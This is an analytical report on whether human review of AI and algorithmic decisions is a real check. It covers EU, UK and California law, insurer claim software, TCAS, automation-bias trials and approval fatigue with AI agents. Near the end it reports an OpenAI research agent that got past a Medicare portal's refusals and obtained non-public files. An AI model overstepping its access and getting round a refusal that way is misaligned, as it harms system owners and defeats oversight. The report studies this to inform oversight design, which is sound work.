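The SCHUFA test also applies to software that advises staff within a single organisation. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, to help its advisers decide what support to offer. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before its planned national launch. The AMS said that its advisers made the final decisions. The authority replied that only non-binding internal guidelines provided for this, and that an adviser might sometimes rely on the profile alone (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

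Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the new test to the AMS algorithm and sent the case back to the lower court. As the court worded it, profiling is a decision if it largely guides the recipient's actions. In September 2025 the lower court found the system lawful because the advisers kept full authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

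NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, lists the safeguards. Advisers had to treat the estimate as a second opinion, discuss it with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and the AMS would monitor whether they were adopting it routinely. The monitoring is the most valuable safeguard because it could show that the estimate had become the decision in practice, which the written instructions forbid. But the AMS never launched the system nationally, so there was no long period of ordinary use to examine. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had already had to delete the data and that the project is over.

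### What counts as human involvement

Britain and California put more weight on the human reviewer. Section 80 of the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers can list cases that do or do not qualify.

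LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, says that human review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent. The British data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

The new law also makes it easier to use automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A company must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. Software that renewed prescriptions without a clinician would therefore probably face a tougher rule in Britain than software that refused loans.

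The same section sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as fully automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have objected but never looked would be enough to keep a decision from counting as fully automated, though she probably would not be enough under the general rule.

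California defines human involvement more precisely. Its privacy regulations, quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), require a reviewer to meet three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

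Kegler Brown explains that if she fails any of them, the business has decided without human involvement. Its software then counts as automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or housing, the business must notify people and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which is close to the SCHUFA test. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that provision in May 2025 after heavy criticism. A business can now avoid the rules by using a competent reviewer, even if her decisions nearly always match the software's.

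To compare the rules, suppose a loan officer reads each applicant's whole file, which includes income, debts and a score from software. She understands the score and may overrule the software, but she refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores.

| Rule | When advice counts as an automated decision | Likely result for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA case | The score plays a determining role | The agency's score is probably an automated decision |
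| UK general rule | No person is meaningfully involved | The bank's refusal is probably not automated |
| UK rule for the intelligence services | No person has an opportunity to influence the decision | It would not be automated |
| California | The reviewer lacks the knowledge, the analysis or the authority | It is not automated |

The loan officer may be doing her job well, since people with low scores often also have low incomes and large debts. Frequent agreement with the score is not enough to tell whether she follows it or reaches the same answer independently. California's rule handles this problem better than the GDPR does, but it depends on evidence of what she read and thought, which is harder to collect than a list of refusals. The rule also does not help an applicant who needs the credit agency to explain a wrong score.

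### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does recognise a category of merely preparatory software. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include credit scoring, hiring and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system used in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of the following:

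- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's preamble gives searching files and translating documents as examples of preparation, so a program that translates an applicant's payslips from Polish would qualify. SCHUFA could not rely on the exemption for preparation by arguing that its score comes before the bank's assessment, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and credit scoring is profiling. The Act thus leads to the same result as the Court's ruling, but nobody has to measure how strongly a bank relies on the score.

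The boundary will be harder to find for software that summarises. A tool that condenses a job application to half a page determines what the recruiter sees, and it could influence the outcome by leaving out the applicant's best qualification. A developer that relies on Article 6(3) makes the first assessment and must document it before selling the system, but it has an interest in calling its product preparatory.

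For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight. The developer must design the system so that the people who supervise it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera images: at least two people must usually verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. In other cases, the Act requires that a reviewer be able to disagree with the system, but it cannot ensure that she ever does.

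The amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until these duties take effect, an applicant's best protection against an automated refusal is Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

### Insurance claims and the seconds per case

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Patients have sued several insurers, alleging that they let software make the decision instead.

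The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with past patients and estimates how long she will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the estimates to override doctors and stop paying too early for the care of members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool helps families and care providers plan, and that staff, not the tool, make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

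The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, which it calls the tool's error rate, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals have shown fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials to be wrong. They provide little evidence about the rest, because the patients who appealed may well have had the strongest cases.

The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth had told managers to keep patients' stays within 1% of the time that nH Predict projected. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to an average, a case manager who allowed one patient an extra week would have had to cut a week from other patients' stays. Employees with such a target might be formally free to disagree with the estimate, but it would largely determine how much care they could approve.

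In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and failed to act in good faith, partly because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The outcome may therefore depend on who actually made those decisions. No court is known to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

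Medicare's rules already forbid what the families describe. Its administrators told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may help predict a patient's length of stay but cannot alone justify ending payment. Insurers must assess the individual patient's condition.

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system is about how quickly the company's doctors deny claims. The program compares the code for a procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's approved list, it sends the claim to a company doctor for denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors could submit fifty denials at a time in ten seconds, without opening the patients' records.

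Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody goes without treatment, since the review comes after it. The last point is fair, though the patient may receive the bill. Whether PxDx is AI doesn't matter here, because a fixed list of codes can decide an outcome as firmly as a language model can.

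If a doctor has nothing to add once the codes do not match, as one could argue in defense of the 1.2 seconds, then Cigna made the decision when it wrote the list, and the doctor's signature on each claim suggests an individual judgment that did not take place. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to go ahead. No final judgment is known.

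California responded with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Health insurers may still use AI and other software in these reviews, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software also must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

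The law restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer may approve claims automatically. That makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Utah's pilot also lets software approve requests and refer doubtful cases to a physician, but a wrongly approved drug can injure someone.

SB 1120 does not set a minimum review time. It would be hard to argue that a doctor considered a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but if the doctor kept the file open for a minute while reading something else, the record would look acceptable. The law also could not have helped the families in the UnitedHealth case, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage plans.

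### An advisory that pilots must obey

In aviation, one kind of advice is designed to work as a decision. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If two aircraft come too close, it first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

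On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The German accident investigators' report of 2004 sets out the last minute:

- 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to the traffic.
- At 43 seconds, the air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone, told the Tupolev to descend.
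- At 36 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew continued to follow the controller.
- At 29 seconds, the controller, who did not know about the TCAS advisories, repeated his instruction to descend.

Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Its pilots treated the advisory as one opinion to weigh against another, as people usually do with advice.

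In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Engineers later made TCAS better at reversing its instructions if one crew did the opposite.

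Obeying TCAS makes sense because the crew has only seconds to act and often cannot see the other aircraft, especially at night. More importantly, each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. A sensible pilot who descends on her own judgment may fly into an aircraft that TCAS has told to descend. A bank employee who overrules a credit score takes no comparable risk, because nobody's safety depends on all lenders following it.

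In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's terms, TCAS gathers the information, analyses it and selects the action, and the pilot carries it out. The word "advisory" here means little more than that the pilot moves the controls, and a company that calls its software advisory may likewise mean only that a person carries out what the software selects. The consequences of ignoring the advice are a better guide to who decides. A pilot would have to justify breaking a rule, and a case manager would have missed her target, if the allegations about naviHealth are right. In both jobs the software largely decides, but aviation authorities say so and test TCAS accordingly, whereas UnitedHealth maintains that its staff make the decisions.

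Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies TCAS advisories. It performs the same manoeuvre the pilot would otherwise have to fly by hand, and she can still disconnect it. By this report's definitions, that makes TCAS part of an acting system on those aircraft.

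## Whether human review is a real check

A person who reviews an AI system's outputs improves the results only if she catches its mistakes and adds few of her own. The legal tests of human involvement cover what she knows and what she may change, but they seldom require anyone to count the errors she misses. Experiments suggest that she can miss many, even when she is trained, experienced and free to disagree.

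### What a reviewer needs

A physician who reviews proposed renewals of a blood-pressure drug can act as a check only if she has five things:

- *Time* to examine each case. At two minutes each, 10,000 proposals would take her 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.
- *Independent information*, meaning facts about the patient that did not reach her through the software. If she has only the software's summary, she can check that the proposal fits the summary but not that the summary is right.
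- *Competence* to recognise a bad proposal, including a plausible one.
- *Authority to refuse* without missing a target or having to defend every refusal to a manager.
- *A workable alternative*, such as an appointment this week. If refusing would leave the patient without tablets, she may approve a doubtful renewal as the lesser harm.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a similar account by Sterz and colleagues. In that account, an overseer needs the power to intervene and enough knowledge to see when she should, which covers most of this list. She also needs self-control, which she can lose when tired, and the motivation to do the job properly.

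In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks on students' test answers. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used their judgment, such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software, so they don't show how many wrong marks a reviewer would miss.

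### What review does to the number of errors

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 3% are wrong. A reviewer checks them all before they take effect. She corrects 60% of the wrong ones but mistakenly overrides 1% of the correct ones.

| | Number of outputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 300 |
| Wrong, and the reviewer catches them | 180 |
| Wrong, and they pass | 120 |
| Correct, but the reviewer overrides them | 97 |
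| Wrong after review | 217 |

The reviewer has caught most of the system's 300 errors, but she has also wrongly changed 1% of its 9,700 correct outputs, which adds 97 new errors. The total has therefore fallen by only 28%.

A better system makes her job harder to justify. If only 1% of the outputs were wrong and she worked just as well, she would let 40 errors through and add 99, leaving 139 errors where the system alone would have made 100. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

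`c × p > f × (1 − p)`

where `p` is the share of outputs that are wrong, `c` is the share of those that she catches, and `f` is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. With her figures, the two sides are equal when about 1.6% of outputs are wrong.

This formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a mistaken refusal means the patient has to make a telephone call and a mistaken approval puts him in hospital, review is worthwhile even when the system is wrong much less than 1.6% of the time.

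An audit after the outputs have taken effect, like the spot checks of renewals planned in Utah, catches far fewer errors. If the same reviewer checks a random 10%, her sample contains about 30 of the 300 errors. She notices about 18 of them, all already in effect, and the other 282 go uncorrected. The developer can still learn from the audit what to fix before the next 10,000 outputs.

### Why a low override rate proves little

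The reviewer in the example overrides 277 outputs, or 2.8%. Organisations can easily collect this figure, but a low override rate does not prove that the software works. The next table shows two clinics that would report the same rate on 10,000 proposals. For simplicity, neither reviewer overrides anything by mistake.

| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
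| Wrong proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 910 |

Nobody can use override rates to tell the clinics apart, because the log records only the errors that someone noticed. Review times help a little, since a reviewer who spends no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones may have stopped reading, though she may also have learned which details matter.

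A clinic can measure her attention directly with *planted errors*. Suppose it mixes 100 proposals it knows are wrong into her ordinary work. If she catches 60, her catch rate is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The planted errors must resemble the software's real ones, and they must be rare, since a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes will look harder than usual. The clinic must also remove every planted error before anything goes to a pharmacy.

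The other method is a *blind second reading*, in which another physician judges the same proposals without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose each finds 180 errors, and 108 of these are the same. The second physician has then found 60% of the errors that the first one found. If she also found 60% of all the errors, there must be 300, including some that neither noticed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if some errors look convincing to everybody, so it is better for the second physician to start from the patient's record without seeing the software's proposal.

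### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. Most experiments measure commission errors, which are easier to stage.

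In the best-known example, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

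Language models give longer and more persuasive advice than a number on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%.

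The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average gap between the groups understates the effect of faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with faulty advice was about twice the average.

But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group did not get, rather than harm from the errors. Other experiments partly address this limitation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations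 of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Citations are more useful than such explanations, though they can mislead too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. For every question, the physician:

1. recorded her own answer;
2. read the answer of CORA, a language-model tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds;
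3. judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer;
4. kept or changed her own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

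These groups are small. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's wrong answer tempting may have been more inclined to find support for it. Even so, the result matters for American device law, which exempts some software if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. Reviewing the sources helped these physicians when the tool was right, but it seems to have made them less critical when the tool was wrong.

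Rarer errors may do less damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. The model showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), whereas the mammography suggestions were wrong 30% of the time once trust had been built, and the faulty advice in Pakistan was wrong half the time. Pathologists became more accurate with AI more often than they became less accurate. They became less accurate in 32 observations, of which only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Experimenters plant many errors because they need enough to measure, so their results indicate how people respond to a wrong output, not how often patients would be harmed.

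### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer also has to stay good at the work she checks. The first evidence from medicine that AI might erode this skill came from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as she works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of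 648 patients after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

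A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
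| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may reverse once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that keeps its AI system and expects its doctors to notice what the software misses. One weakness of the Norwegian study is that three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

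Neither study shows that patients would be better off without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Colonoscopists who use AI still steer the camera and inspect the bowel themselves, so they get constant practice. But a physician who only approves renewals gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge, and her skill could fade faster.

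### Approving what software agents do

People who use AI agents often review their actions while also trying to get their own work done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement undermines itself, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper takes a position and reports no experiment of its own. The argument runs as follows:

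1. An agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than a user can follow them.
2. It repeatedly asks her for permission, until she stops paying attention to what she approves. This is *approval fatigue*.
3. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill to judge it.
4. Developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If she approves whatever is easy to skim, training favours agents whose plans are easy to skim, whether or not they are sound.

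The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the first two, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who describe checking as tedious, as well as research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan and to assume that code was correct if it passed automated tests. This is direct evidence of shortcuts, though some shortcuts are sensible. The evidence for the third step comes largely from other kinds of automation and from studies of skill and attention, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results make this step less certain. The fourth is a reasonable prediction from how developers train models, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential loop.

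One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise one step in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that users will fail to adapt. An experienced user might learn which requests deserve attention, or she might learn to click faster, and her approval rate would look much the same in either case. Planted errors could show which had happened. The test needs a copy of the system that cannot affect anything outside it, because an agent that really carried out the errors she approved might do harm.

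### Green on false reassurance and Elish on blame

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two faults. The policies assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the research does not support, and this assumption legitimises algorithms that governments should not be using.

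Suppose an agency wants software that predicts which families will neglect their children, and critics show that it is often wrong. The agency answers them by promising that a social worker will review every prediction, then puts the software into use. But nobody has made it more accurate or tested whether social workers can tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using the software, the agency would have to justify it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to examine both.

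In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examines who gets blamed when an automated system fails. She compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and its makers, because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure she could hardly control. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take control without warning and, because of automation, had little practice at this kind of flying.

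The same could happen to a physician who has to approve 400 renewals a day. If one of them injures a patient, the clinic and the software company can both blame her because she signed it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

A defender of oversight can answer Elish that personal responsibility also protects patients. A physician who could lose her licence has a strong reason to refuse a dangerous renewal, and her professional standing makes the refusal hard to ignore. This works when she has time to read the case and an alternative to offer the patient. At 400 renewals in an eight-hour shift, she has little more than a minute for each, however much she fears blame.

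Green's argument is harder to answer in principle, but its strength depends on how badly people review. If an agency can show that its reviewers catch most errors and add few of their own, it has met his main demand.

### When review works better

Better interfaces can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

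The trial cannot show which of these additions helped. The colours were also based on the average rating of three other language models, so the doctors were partly relying on more AI. If all the models make the same mistake, it will be marked green.

Software could also make the reviewer record her own answer before it shows its suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first. This precaution adds little work when the reviewer would have to examine the case anyway, but it is only a partial defence. The physicians who used CORA had all written down their own answers first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

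Limits on workload address fatigue more directly because they don't rely on reviewers noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They would also let software check whatever needs no judgment and group an agent's related actions into one review, so that reviewers get fewer requests. They also suggest separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when they approve.

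Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the outputs most likely to be wrong, if they can identify them. CORA was wrong on 24 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Most of the raters found no supporting citation for 38 of its answers, which included 13 of the 24 errors. Checking those 38 answers carefully, a fifth of the total, would have covered more than half of the errors. The other 11 errors had citations that looked sound, and the physicians were most easily misled by answers of this kind.

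Even a careful reviewer may do worse than the system she reviews. The counts in Chanda and colleagues' paper imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Other trials have also failed to show that doctors add to what a chatbot can do alone:

- Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well by itself.
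- Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 clinicians. *AI Consilium* reports that they did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether its opinion came first or second, but not demonstrably better than AI alone.

These trials all used written cases or questions, so the model had the same information as the doctor. In a clinic, a doctor can also notice that a patient is short of breath or has not understood the question. The trials leave out this advantage, which is one of the doctor's main ones, so their results apply best to reviewers who see only what is on the screen.

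*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Unlike most of the people judging hotel reviews, the bird-watchers knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

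## Where human approval should be required

Reviewers miss errors and add some of their own, but few people would conclude that software should launch missiles or make promises to a neighbouring state by itself. The case for keeping AI systems advisory in such high-stakes work has three premises:

1. A system that executes its own choices removes the last point at which a person could have stopped an effect.
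2. Some effects are permanent.
3. Someone has to answer for serious harm, and she can fairly do so only if she was able to prevent it.

The conclusion is that a person should approve every high-stakes action before a system carries it out.

### Testing the premises

Even when software acts by itself, a human check sometimes remains. For example, a pharmacist can still refuse to fill a prescription that software issued without a doctor's approval. Where reviewers are overloaded, letting the software act by itself removes a check that was already weak.

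An action does not need human approval just because its effect is permanent. Insulin pumps, for example, safely deliver doses that nobody has approved and nobody can take back. Waiting for approval can also do permanent damage, for example if a patient has a stroke before she gets her blood-pressure drug.

The premise about answerability is partly a moral claim, and a reasonable one. But the person who answers for an action need not be the one who approves it. A pump's manufacturer can answer for the pump's dosing software because its employees could have designed and tested the software better, even though none of them could have stopped a particular dose. A reviewer with a minute per case may be less able to prevent harm than those employees were.

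The premises therefore support requiring human approval only for actions whose effects would be serious and hard to repair, and only when the approver has the time and information to recognise a bad action. If she lacks either, her approval does not provide the check that the argument calls for.

### A research task that became a breach

The argument also assumes that an organisation knows which of its systems are advisory. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia, and its purpose was to find and report figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the block and obtained non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal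 file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The assignment described what OpenAI wanted from the agent but did not limit which requests it could send. Only permissions could do that, meaning the access OpenAI gave the agent and the access the portal's security actually allowed, and both were too loose. The agent could reach live government websites, and according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it lacked the safeguards usual in public models. The portal was an old system that could refuse a request but could not enforce the refusal.

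An approval step at the end of the task would not have helped, because the reviewer would have seen a spending figure but not the requests behind it. Reading a file can also have lasting effects, because once a system has copied a confidential file, its owner cannot be sure that every copy is gone. A ministry that gives a drafting tool access to its archives should therefore decide which files the tool can open, as well as who approves the drafts.

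Nobody was in a position to stop the agent. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and notified Australia on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that by November the government had accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes another recommendation, a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would make companies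 answerable without requiring anyone to approve each action. Reasonable steps were available in this case, since OpenAI has told Australia's parliament that it now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unplanned ways.

### A fixed prohibition

Some researchers would ban the most autonomous systems outright. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a paper that preceded the one on approval fatigue, rank systems by how much of a program the model controls:

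1. The model's output has no influence on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and the details to give it.
4. The model decides which step to take next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

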